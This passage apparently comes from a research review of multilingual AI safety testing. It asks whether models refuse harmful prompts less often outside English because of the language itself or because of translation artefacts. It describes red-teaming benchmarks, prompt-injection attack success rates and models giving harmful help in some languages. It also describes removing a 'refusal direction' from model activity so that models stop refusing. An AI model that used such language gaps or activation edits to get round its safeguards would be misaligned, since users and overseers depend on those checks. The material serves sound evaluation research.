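Changing the translator shifted the result by 4.5 points in Igbo and 3.3 points in Hindi. The shift hardly matters in Igbo, where the effect was about 30 points, but it removed most of the effect in Hindi. As a rough guide for similar tests, a language gap of 3 or 4 points measured with a single translator may reflect only that translator's wording.

The second translator also changed the answers the models gave after reading the page. In Hindi, the share of these answers that were harmful fell from 65.2% to 59.9%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone from 63.0% to 49.1%. In Igbo, the average barely changed.

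Both translators were OpenAI models, so they may translate in similar ways. Swapping between less similar translators, such as the human and machine translators that Deng and colleagues compared, is a stricter test.

Nawal and colleagues also removed every translation that any of three judge models rated inadequate. For Igbo, this left 202 of the 296 requests, and the average increase across all ten models fell from 27.5 to 23.3 points. Clear mistranslations can therefore explain only a small part of the Igbo result. However, the judge models checked whether the translation preserved meaning and intent, so they might have accepted one that was merely more polite. The researchers could not find suitable native speakers to check the requests, and they acknowledge that automatic checks do not establish that two versions are equivalent in tone or culture.

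Translation seems unlikely to explain the whole Igbo effect. It would have to add more than 20 points through changes that two translators both made and three judges all missed. The same argument can't be made for Hindi.

### Changing the answer language instead

In one experiment in the same study, Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful request in English and told the model to answer either in English or in another language. The fetched page was translated into that other language and was the same in both conditions. Because the request didn't change, a softer translation of it can't explain any difference between the conditions.

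The four proprietary models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when answering in English and 57.4% of the time when answering in the other language. The increase was 12.3 percentage points for Chinese and Hindi (95% interval 9.2 to 15.5) and 1.4 points for Igbo and Swahili, where the interval included zero.

The design estimates only part of the language effect, which is what happens when a model has to write in another language. It does not test how well the model recognises a harmful request that it reads in Hindi. The judge also had to compare answers in different languages. The increase was still 6.0 points when the researchers translated the answers into English first, so any trouble the judge had with other languages probably does not explain most of it.

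### Prompts that native speakers write or adapt

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a benchmark of native-written prompts, matched across languages, would settle whether translation explains their results. Such prompts contain no translationese and are closer to what speakers would really ask. But they are hard to match. An English speaker and a Bengali speaker will write different requests about fraud, and one may be easier to refuse.

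A tester could give writers in both languages the same short scenario, such as wanting to read a sibling's diary in secret, and ask them to phrase the request as they naturally would. This keeps the situation the same while letting the wording vary. Each language would need many writers, because individuals differ in how blunt they are and a difference between two writers could be mistaken for a difference between the languages.

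*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of about 45,000 items in twelve languages. It combines native material from forums and social media, translations of English safety datasets, and versions of some of those translations adapted to the local language and culture. In samples of 500 items, people found errors in 71% of plain machine translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. Adaptation, in which a language model assessed and revised the translations and human annotators then corrected them, reduced the error rates to 12% and 3%.

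The benchmark's overall scores for each language do not separate the causes of a gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score (lower is safer) was 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 28.3 in Hungarian, but some of this spread may come from the prompts, since native material differs between languages. Ning and colleagues labeled every item with one of 23 types of harm and one of four severity levels, so a tester could instead compare native and translated Bengali prompts of the same type and severity. This would estimate the translation effect within a single language, although two prompts about serious fraud can still contain very different requests.

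The same difficulty arises in knowledge tests. Lin and colleagues compared scores on translated Chinese questions with scores on questions from real Chinese exams. Two Chinese models did worse on the translated questions, by 7.8 and 12.5 points, while GPT-4o did equally well on both. This could be because the Chinese models are better at natural Chinese or because they know more about the subjects of Chinese exams.

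Rewriting the translated prompts in the target language keeps their content more constant. When Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite translated Chinese questions to sound more natural, accuracy rose by 10.3 points on questions that had many traces of English and fell by 1.5 points on those that had few. Both figures exclude one model whose answers were hard to read automatically. In a refusal test, the same step would show how much translationese affects refusals within one language, as long as the rewriting did not make the harmful request clearer or milder.

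Translationese could also have the opposite effect, inflating safety scores. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on translated data adapt to the traces of translation and then score too well on tests that share them. If the same holds for refusals, a translated benchmark would overstate how safe a model with translated safety training is for actual speakers.

### Literal and localised versions of the same prompt

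Adapted prompts stay closer to the original request. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* introduces LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers first corrected machine translations of English prompts, then rewrote them with local expressions and settings. Each request therefore has a literal and a localised version in the same language, and comparing a model's responses to the two should show how much the wording and context carried over from English matter.

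One experiment measured how strongly literal and localised prompts activate the direction that separates harmful from harmless English prompts inside a model. A score of 100% would mean that harmful and harmless prompts in another language differ along that direction as much as they do in English. The score was between −8% and 9% for every combination of three models and four languages except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones. Localisation never changed the score by more than about 3 percentage points.

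On this measure, making the wording more local does little to close the gap with English. That is some evidence against literal wording as the main cause, but the localised prompts began as translations and may keep traces of them, and rewriting the setting can change how serious a request seems. The paper also reports that the internal representations of the two versions are very similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Part of that similarity is automatic, because the calculation compares both versions with the same harmless prompts.

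LoDNA provides little evidence about actual refusals. The researchers did not trust judge models in these languages, so they calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase. This probability averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. Because the average for literal prompts was already close to zero, localisation could barely have lowered it. The models may also have refused using phrases that the researchers did not measure.

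Neuwinger and colleagues labelled complete answers and found that localising prompts lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models on HarmBench and six of seven on the adversarial prompts. When they changed only the filled-in term, local and generic terms succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term succeeded with both. The average difference can therefore be near zero even when many individual results change in opposite directions.

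### Harmless twins

A harmless version of a prompt can also serve as a control. For the diary prompt, the harmless version is "Explain how to read my sister's diary at her request". If a tester translates both prompts, a change that affects every prompt in the new language should appear in the responses to both.

Let *H* be the refusal rate for harmful prompts and *N* the rate for their harmless twins, in English (E) and in another language (L). The calculation is called a difference-in-differences:

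(*H*ᴇ − *H*ʟ) − (*N*ᴇ − *N*ʟ)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of their harmless twins in English, and 88% and 25% in the other language. The refusal rate for harmful prompts falls by only 2 points, but the rate for harmless twins rises by 20. The gap between the two rates therefore shrinks by 22 points, from 85 to 63, which means the model is much worse at telling the two kinds of prompt apart in the other language.

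In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful prompts outside English, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages.

The subtraction removes any effect that is equal for both kinds of prompt, such as a general reluctance to answer in a language or a reaction to awkward grammar. It does not remove the effect of a translation that changes only how harmful a prompt is. If the Spanish diary prompt reads as a question about a newspaper, the harmful version has become milder, while its harmless twin is still harmless. The whole loss of refusals then stays in the result and looks like the model's failure to recognise harm in Spanish.

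In their tool study, Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful instruction with a harmless request to summarise the same web page. The table shows how often the models fetched the page. The last column is calculated from unrounded rates.

| Models | Language | Harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four proprietary models | English | 39.1 | 95.5 | 56.5 |
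| | Hindi | 43.4 | 94.7 | 51.3 |
| | Igbo | 73.3 | 95.3 | 22.0 |
| Four open models (3–14 billion weights) | English | 61.7 | 97.2 | 35.5 |
| | Igbo | 92.2 | 93.7 | 1.4 |

In Igbo, the small open models fetched pages for harmful requests almost as often as for harmless ones. The researchers argue that this rules out the simpler explanation that unfamiliar languages make models more likely to use any tool they have. The harmless requests are a weak check because the models already fetched over 95% of those pages in English. Even a strong general tendency to use the tool could have raised that rate by only a few percentage points. Harmless requests that led to a fetch about 40% of the time in English would have been a better comparison.

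Twins also have to be harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues asked people with safety expertise to review a sample of their prompts, and the reviewers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. Some refusals of supposedly harmless prompts may therefore be reasonable. Much of this error cancels out if the doubtful twins are equally common in every language, but it may not when a program fills the gaps with different words in each language.

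### Why keeping only the prompts a model understood can mislead

Another control is to ask the model what each prompt means and keep only those it understood, but this can bias the comparison because the language itself affects which prompts remain. The filter is meant to ensure that the remaining refusals reflect safety training and not poor comprehension.

Suppose a test has 50 plain requests and 50 indirect ones. Of the requests it understands, the model refuses 98% of the plain ones and 80% of the indirect ones in every language. In English it understands all 100 and refuses 49 + 40 = 89, or 89%. In another language it understands all the plain requests but only 10 of the indirect ones. It refuses 49 + 8 = 57 of the 60 it understands, or 95%. The model looks 6 points safer in the other language, although it refuses each type of request at the same rate in both languages when it understands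 them.

Comparing the same 60 requests in both languages removes this false gap, since the English rate for them is also 95%. But the result then covers only those 60 requests, which are mostly plain, and leaves out the 40 that the model failed to understand in the other language. Filtering out those 40 removes part of the language effect from the estimate if the translations were good, or part of the translation effect if they were bad, and the comparison can't show which happened.

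A comprehension check can bias a refusal test if it asks the model to identify the harm in a request. Nawal and colleagues asked models to summarise each request's harmful goal in English and label its intent. The four small open models recovered 99.2% of the goals in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four lowest-resource languages. A model that passes this check has already recognised much of what makes the request harmful, so keeping only the prompts it passes leaves out the cases where it missed the harm. A refusal test should count those cases too.

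With copyright requests excluded, when these models understood the request, they gave harmful answers after fetching the page at similar rates in English (67.9%) and the low-resource languages (71.0%). When they didn't understand it, the rate was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the low-resource languages. This fits the idea that poor comprehension can make a model look safer. The researchers describe such patterns only as associations, because the comprehension checks and the audited answers came from separate outputs. Understood requests may also differ from the others in many ways. Zhou and colleagues' comprehension check has the same problem.

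Filtering the prompts can cause a similar bias. In Zhou and colleagues' component study, a judge checked whether each prompt had kept its intent, and its rejection rate varied between language configurations by more than chance would explain. If the researchers had kept every prompt that passed, they would have compared different sets of requests across configurations. They avoided this by keeping only the behaviours that passed in all nine configurations.

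Any step after the change of language can select prompts in this way, including a model's decision whether to fetch a page. Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo, so its rates of harmful answers after a fetch cover very different sets of requests in the two languages. Nawal and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a request led to both a fetch and a harmful answer, as a share of all requests except the few whose answers could not be scored. For the four proprietary models, that rate rose from 17.7% in English to 55.3% in Igbo.

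## Can analysis separate the two causes afterwards?

Most published refusal tests contain only English prompts and their translations. Researchers have tried to explain the gaps between languages in this data by fitting statistical models that estimate how much each prompt, language and language model contributes, and by measuring what happens inside the language models. Both approaches find real patterns, but neither can separate a language effect from a translation effect, because the translated prompts are exactly the non-English ones.

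### Item response theory

Item response theory, which grew largely out of educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. A raw exam score treats all questions alike, so a weaker pupil with an easy exam can outscore a stronger pupil with a hard one. Item response theory adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each pupil answered.

In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*:

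P(correct) = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*z*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is 2 points higher has an 88% chance. A common extension multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by the question's discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones.

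Translating an exam may make some questions harder than others. Testing specialists use the term differential item functioning when two groups of equal ability do not find the same question equally difficult. Earlier research on translated aptitude tests traced such differences to changes in linguistic difficulty, question format and cultural familiarity.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for these shifts in language model benchmarks. They gave about 100 open models school mathematics problems in 11 languages and general knowledge questions in seven. After they adjusted for each language's overall difficulty, 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were still significantly harder or easier than in English. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%.

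Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the affected questions. But a model that doesn't know one important Swahili word would have the same trouble with a perfect translation.

### A model of refusals in ten languages

Zhang and colleagues adapted this method to refusals. The test-takers are language models, the questions are harmful prompts, and the "correct" answer is a safe one, which in practice nearly always means a refusal. The probability that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L* is

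P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How safe language model *j* is in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe that model is in language *L* |
| β_i | How hard it is to get a safe answer to prompt *i* in English |
| γ_L | Extra difficulty that all prompts share in language *L* |
| τ_iL | Extra difficulty of prompt *i* in language *L*, beyond γ_L |
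| α_i | How sharply prompt *i* separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, so the values for every other language are differences from English.

Take the diary prompt, with invented values. Let θ be 1.5, β 0.3 and α 2. In English, the chance of a safe answer is

σ(2 × (1.5 − 0.3)) = σ(2.4) = 92%.

Suppose that the model is slightly less safe in Spanish (δ = −0.2) and that all prompts are slightly harder in Spanish (γ = 0.2). If nothing is unusual about this prompt, the chance falls to

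σ(2 × (1.3 − 0.5)) = σ(1.6) = 83%.

If the prompt is also harder in Spanish than other prompts are, with τ = 0.4, the chance becomes

σ(2 × (1.3 − 0.9)) = σ(0.8) = 69%.

Part of the 23-point drop therefore comes from the model and the language in general, and part is specific to this prompt. In a real analysis, the researchers know only the answers and have to estimate all the other numbers from them.

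Separating the two causes requires some assumptions. If every prompt became harder to refuse in Spanish, the equation would fit equally well with a large γ or with a large τ for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages. They first discarded prompts that almost always or almost never got a safe answer, then ranked the rest with a standard test for differential item functioning.

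The analysis also makes prior assumptions about the likely values of τ. For the anchors, the prior keeps τ very close to zero. For the other 275 prompts, a "horseshoe" prior pulls most values towards zero but lets a few become large when there is clear evidence in the data. A change that affects most prompts in a language therefore tends to be included in γ, while τ accounts for the prompts that differ from that pattern.

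The equation may distort τ by giving each prompt the same discrimination α in every language. Dhar and colleagues found that discrimination changes far more in translation than difficulty does. For the mathematics problems, agreement between languages on item rankings was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings.

### The English reversal

The 16 models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Each of their 61 configurations (a model at one randomness setting) answered all 3,150 MultiJail prompts ten times, giving about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored each answer from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the researchers counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe.

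The 22 configurations with their highest unsafe rate in English were all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is fairer to count each model once, at one standard setting. By that count, English had the highest unsafe rate for 6 of 16 models. If the ten languages were equally safe, this would happen by chance for only one or two of the 16.

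The largest reversal is in the Grok models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their unsafe rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the Grok models that reason first, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

A low rate in Bengali could mean that Grok did not understand the prompts. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a second judge model look for answers that showed Grok had not understood the language. They then removed those answers, along with requests that xAI's system had blocked, and recalculated the rates.

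| Grok, 50,400 answers per language | Answers showing incomprehension (%) | Unsafe rate before (%) | Unsafe rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Javanese | 4.0 | 15.4 | 16.1 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
| Bengali | 0.7 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

No rate changed by as much as one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that showed the reversal and confirmed that the English answer gave detailed help while the low-resource-language answer was a short refusal. So Grok does seem to refuse more in these languages.

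The audit can't rule out a translation effect, though. Under its instructions, any answer that engages with the content counts as a sign of understanding. A model that answered the Bengali question about warming a car would pass, even though the question was no longer about hot-wiring. A model that refused because the translation sounded more formal and explicit would also pass.

The reversal also depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on XSafety, which was translated from English with Google Translate rather than by human translators. English again had the highest unsafe rate in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations newly showed the reversal and eight Grok configurations no longer did. The two counts aren't strictly comparable because six of the nine other languages were new, but half of the Grok configurations lost the reversal when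 the prompts and languages changed.

Newer results are less striking. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives safety scores from 0 to 1 for English prompts and for a pool of four languages that includes English. Most of the 12 models without perfect scores scored lower on the pool, by 0.03 on average. Two DeepSeek models each scored 0.03 higher on the pool, and Grok 4.3, a later model than those in Zhang and colleagues' study, scored 0.72 on both. English prompts make up a quarter of the pool, so the differences between English and the other three languages are about a third larger than these figures.

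### What can the 1% figure show?

Zhang and colleagues call translation quality a minor factor because it explains only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps, τ. Four automatic quality measures had an average correlation with τ of about −0.10 within each language, and squaring this gives the 1%.

This figure says nothing about a translation effect that all the prompts in a language share. Suppose that translation into Bengali makes every prompt a little milder. The equation has no separate term for this change, so it ends up in γ, the difficulty of Bengali as a whole. Write γ as the sum of a language effect λ and a shared translation effect κ:

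γ_L = λ_L + κ_L

The probability depends on λ and κ only through their sum. In the diary example, where γ was 0.2, the chance of a safe answer is 83% whether λ is 0.2 and κ is zero or λ is zero and κ is 0.2. If translation shifted every prompt equally, it would explain none of the variation in τ, however large the shift was.

Other kinds of translation effect end up in other terms:

| Effect of translation | Where it appears |
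|---|---|
| Makes all prompts in a language easier or harder to refuse | γ_L |
| Changes some prompts more than others | τ_iL |
| Changes refusals more in some models than in others | δ_jL |
| Removes English wording that models knew from training | γ_L if most prompts were familiar, τ_iL in every language if only a few were |

Even γ and δ are not fully separate. Raising both γ for Bengali and every model's δ for Bengali by 0.1 leaves all the predictions unchanged, so how a change is divided between them depends only on the prior assumptions.

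### When the anchors move too

The anchors help separate γ from τ only if translation left their difficulty unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested their method for selecting anchors on simulated data in which they had deliberately shifted the difficulty of some prompts. The table shows how many of the 40 chosen anchors were shifted prompts.

| Prompts shifted (%) | Shifted anchors, shifts in both directions (%) | Shifted anchors, all shifts in one direction (%) | Shifted anchors with random choice (%) |
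|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 25 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 24 |
| 40 | 2.4 | 33.8 | 40 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 50 |

The method works well when translation makes some prompts harder to refuse and others easier. If translation shifts half of the prompts in the same direction, the method does worse than choosing at random, because the shifted prompts begin to look normal. Their shift then becomes part of γ, and the prompts that translation didn't affect can appear unusually easy to refuse.

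The researchers also ran a more realistic simulation, in which the share of shifted anchors never rose above 27%. But they acknowledge that it can't confirm their estimates of τ, because they drew the simulated shifts from those same estimates. Softening could push many prompts in one direction, and nobody has measured how many MultiJail prompts it affects.

### Rare errors and noisy quality scores

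The 1% figure also shows little about how a bad translation affects an individual prompt. In the three languages that native speakers rated, poor translations had an average τ of 0.582, compared with 0.125 for good ones. With an average discrimination of 2.72, that difference of 0.457 would lower a 90% chance of a safe answer to about 72%.

Poor translations are too rare to explain much of the overall variation, however. They make up 40 of the 945 rated pairs, or 4.2%. The contribution of such a difference to the variance is roughly

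0.042 × 0.958 × 0.457² ≈ 0.008,

while the total variance of τ, estimated from the averages the paper gives for each quarter of the prompts, is at least 0.7. An 18-point drop on every poorly translated prompt is therefore compatible with a figure of about 1%.

But the drop is very uneven. The 40 translations with errors have an average τ of 0.582, which makes a total of about 23.3, and the six severe mistranslations that Zhang and colleagues list account for 20.6 of that. The remaining 34 have an average τ of about 0.08, lower than the good translations' 0.125. Removing the largest values lowers any average, so this doesn't prove that the other 34 errors had no effect, but the contrast between 0.582 and 0.125 does depend on those six. The largest τ among them, 8.2, is for the Bengali version of the hot-wiring prompt, which also has a very high τ in languages where no rater found a mistranslation.

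The automatic quality measures have a further weakness, their low correlation with the native speakers' ratings (from 0.09 in Chinese to 0.29 in Bengali). A noisy measure of quality makes the relation between quality and refusals look weaker than it is. If the automatic scores are related to τ only through the quality that a native speaker would see, a rough correction for Bengali is

−0.10 ÷ 0.29 ≈ −0.34,

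which would raise the explained share from 1% to about 12%. The same correction for Chinese gives a correlation below −1, which is impossible, so the method can't provide a reliable estimate. It only illustrates how much a weak control can hide.

The native speakers' ratings are a more direct test, and they support Zhang and colleagues. The ratings had almost no correlation with τ (−0.010). They also have limits. Each language had only one rater, and 89% of the translations received one of the top two scores, which leaves little variation to compare. Still, if visible translation faults were a major cause of the prompt-specific gaps, the correlation should have been stronger.

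Quality ratings also miss part of the translation effect, because a translation that deserves the top rating can still replace wording that a model knows from its training. There is a hint of this in the estimates of τ. Their strongest common pattern is similar in all nine languages, so a prompt with a large gap in one language tends to have large gaps in the others. English prompts that models refuse exceptionally reliably would produce this pattern, since τ measures every translation against the English version, whereas separate mistakes by nine sets of translators would not.

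When the researchers used other languages as the reference, any two lists of the 100 largest gaps shared about 55 on average. That is far more than chance would produce, but almost half of each list still depends on the reference language.

### How strong is the reply about translation artefacts?

Of the replies that Zhang and colleagues give to the suspicion that translation explains their main findings, the best is that every model received the same translations, yet the models differ in direction. GPT models often had their highest unsafe rates in Swahili or Javanese, while Grok had its highest in English. In the equation, the difference between two models' changes from English to Bengali comes from

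δ_Grok − δ_GPT,

because γ and τ are the same for both and cancel out. A translation effect that is equal for both models cannot turn one model's gap around while leaving the other's in place. This works like a control group, and it needs neither native speakers nor anchors.

The translation effect could still differ between models. If the English prompts contain slang or persuasive phrasing that works on Grok but not on GPT models, losing it in translation would make Grok's responses safer and leave the GPT models' responses unchanged. This is a real possibility because the MultiJail prompts were originally in English, and Zhang and colleagues mention a version of it. The comparison therefore shows that the companies' models differ, but it does not measure the language effect in any of them.

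The equation's accurate predictions do not separate the two causes either. When the researchers hid a random fifth of the data, the equation ranked a safe result above an unsafe one 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. This shows that τ describes stable differences between prompts, which could come from either cause. The equation also reached 87.5% on a language left out of the data used to fit it. The simpler methods the researchers tried did much worse on that test, but they did not include an obvious one, predicting from a prompt's average result in the other nine languages.

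### Refusal directions in 14 languages

Measurements inside a model don't depend on judging its answers, so they might seem to avoid these problems. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured how models represent harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. (This is a different Wang from the one behind XSafety.) As in Aziz and colleagues' work, the difference between the average activity on harmful and on harmless prompts gives a direction, here called the refusal direction.

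The directions were nearly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction from a model's activity made it stop refusing in the other languages too, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well. Adding the English direction made Gemma-2-9B refuse nearly every harmful prompt in most languages, and reduced the share it failed to refuse in Yoruba from 58% to 28%.

If models have much the same refusal mechanism in every language, why do they refuse less in some of them? Wang and colleagues conclude that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, so the signal that triggers a refusal is weaker. They measure the separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from prompts of its own kind and *b* its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is

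*s* = (*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all prompts. It approaches 1 when the two groups are compact and far apart, and is near zero when they overlap.

| | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, silhouette score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts not refused (%) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 82.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, silhouette score | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
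| Gemma-2-9B, harmful prompts not refused (%) | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 56.6 |

English has the highest score in both models, but in Llama the score predicts refusals poorly. The score is lowest in German, where Llama refused nearly everything, and higher in Yoruba, where Llama refused only about 17% of the harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group but lie too close to the harmless ones.

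Ivanova found a closer match between separation and refusals in Qwen2.5-14B. The silhouette score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 92.0% in Tajik and 87.9% in Bashkir. At the layer where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, though the two were more similar in later layers. So the directions are not parallel in every language, at least not at the same layer.

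### Could translation produce the same geometry?

Machine translation could cause both of Wang and colleagues' main results. They translated all their prompts from English with Google Translate. Suppose that translation softens the harmful prompts, so that inside the model their average moves a fraction *f* of the way towards the harmless average. If *d* is the original difference between the averages, the new one is

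(1 − *f*) × *d*,

which points in the same direction but is shorter. Random translation errors would largely cancel out in the averages, but they would scatter the individual prompts. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 8 in English, the silhouette score is 0.50. If softening reduces *b* to 6 and scatter raises *a* to 5, it falls to 0.17. The result is a parallel direction with weaker separation, even in a model that understands the other language perfectly. A model that recognises harm less well in that language would produce the same picture.

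The choice of data also makes parallel directions more likely. Before calculating the direction for each language, Wang and colleagues removed harmful prompts that the model showed little tendency to refuse in that language. This probably excluded many of the prompts that translation had softened most.

Some evidence suggests that translation is not the main cause. Wang and colleagues translated the test prompts back into English and compared their meaning with the originals. On a scale where 100 means identical, German scored 89 and Yoruba 72, yet Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German. Gemma did better in German, as one would expect if translation mattered. In LoDNA, giving the prompts more local wording barely changed the internal signal.

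Ivanova's results are harder to interpret because separation was weakest in Bashkir, the language whose machine translations she was least confident about. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

The harmful and harmless prompts in these studies also come from different collections. The harmless ones are everyday instructions, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject and style too. Some of the clear separation in English may reflect those differences, which translation could blur. *Minionese* (2026), the benchmark that pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless twin, largely avoids this problem. Separation still declined in lower-resource languages in all three models tested, although harm remained detectable in all but the very lowest-resource ones. However, the benchmark translates only the words that differ between the twins, so a translation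 that softened those words would directly reduce the separation.

The study by Aziz and colleagues found that models usually still register harm in low-resource languages, but it is not an independent check on the translations because it uses the same collection of prompts as Wang and colleagues. It also labels a translated prompt as harmful whenever the English original was, so if translation made a prompt harmless, the study would count it as harm the model missed. Such prompts would have lowered the scores, which makes the positive result more convincing but also makes the remaining weakness in some languages harder to attribute to the models.

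Experiments that alter a model's activity keep the prompt fixed, so translation can't explain the change they cause. When Ivanova added the English direction to Qwen's activity, the share of harmful Bashkir prompts that the model failed to refuse fell from 88% to 41%. The model can evidently refuse in Bashkir when the signal is strong enough. But the experiment doesn't show why the signal was weak, because adding the direction would also increase refusals if translation had softened the prompts.

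Wang and colleagues had much of the material for a better test, because they had already translated harmful prompts back into English to check the translations and to let a classifier judge the models' answers. If they had translated the harmless prompts back too, they could have measured how well the models separate harmful from harmless prompts after both translations. Llama's silhouette score, which measures this separation, was 0.50 for the original English prompts and 0.22 for the German ones. A score near 0.22 for the prompts translated back from German would suggest that translation caused the drop. A score near 0.50 would suggest that the language caused it, unless the second translation had corrected distortions introduced by the first.

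## How should such a test be run and reported?

In early 2025, government institutes from several countries ran a joint multilingual test and published an unusually detailed account of it. They had people check the answers in every language, which few studies do. However, their test had no control for translation, which is also the main weakness of most other tests.

### The joint test led by Singapore

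*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, French, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The results label the models A and B without revealing which is which.

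The full set has 699 prompts, including some harmless ones. It has 251 prompts that test prompt injection (text that tries to make a model ignore its instructions or reveal a secret), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes say they translated over 6,000 prompts. Nine complete translations would total 6,291, but the Cantonese test covered only 148 prompts and the Farsi test 248.

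The institutes used both human and machine translation, and native speakers checked the results. Translators had to leave names, numerals, computer code and ciphers unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they knew the official equivalent. These rules prevent some errors, but they left English names in sentences in other languages, so some translated prompts were mixed-language.

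Some meanings still shifted in translation. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it (*menyalin*), which sounds more innocent, and this affected the response. Machine translations into Cantonese often drifted into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

People labelled whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. The models were weakest against prompt injection. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of those prompts.

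The Korean team also compared the prompt-injection results pair by pair. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 pairs and only in English in 29, a split far too uneven to be due to chance. If the count covers both models, the success rates differ by about 14 percentage points.

The models were not always safest in English. The overall gap between English and French was only about 1 point, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points better in English on prompt injection. The privacy set has only 36 prompts, so the French advantage comes from two or three answers per model.

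Those privacy prompts come from AnswerCarefully, a collection originally in Japanese, so both the English and the French versions are translations. The prompt-injection set began in English. A translation effect would produce this pattern, but the two sets also test different harms. The institutes would have had the crossed design described earlier if they had used prompts written in Japanese and prompts written in English about the same harms.

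### Where the judge and the people disagreed

A judge model labelled the same answers, and its labels differed from the human labels most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), followed by Farsi, French and Korean. The Japanese team published full counts for each model's 400 answers to one group of prompts.

| Japanese answers | Unacceptable, by judge | Unacceptable, by people | Refusals, by judge | Refusals, by people |
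|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 41 | 81 | 67 | 152 |
| Model 2 | 11 | 30 | 150 | 224 |

The judge never marked an answer unacceptable when the people accepted it, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. Disagreements across the languages most often came from answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful detail.

In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the answer, while in Swahili it labelled more answers as refusals than people did. Those errors alone would make a model seem to refuse more in Swahili than in Farsi.

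The true disagreement may be larger than these figures show, because the Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Human labels also varied. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

### What an industry body and a review recommend

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published the brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but much of its advice applies to any refusal test. The Forum recommends validating judge models separately in each language and reporting results by language, type of harm and method of questioning, along with how often the raters disagreed. It warns against relying on a single overall score or on machine-translated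 English benchmarks alone.

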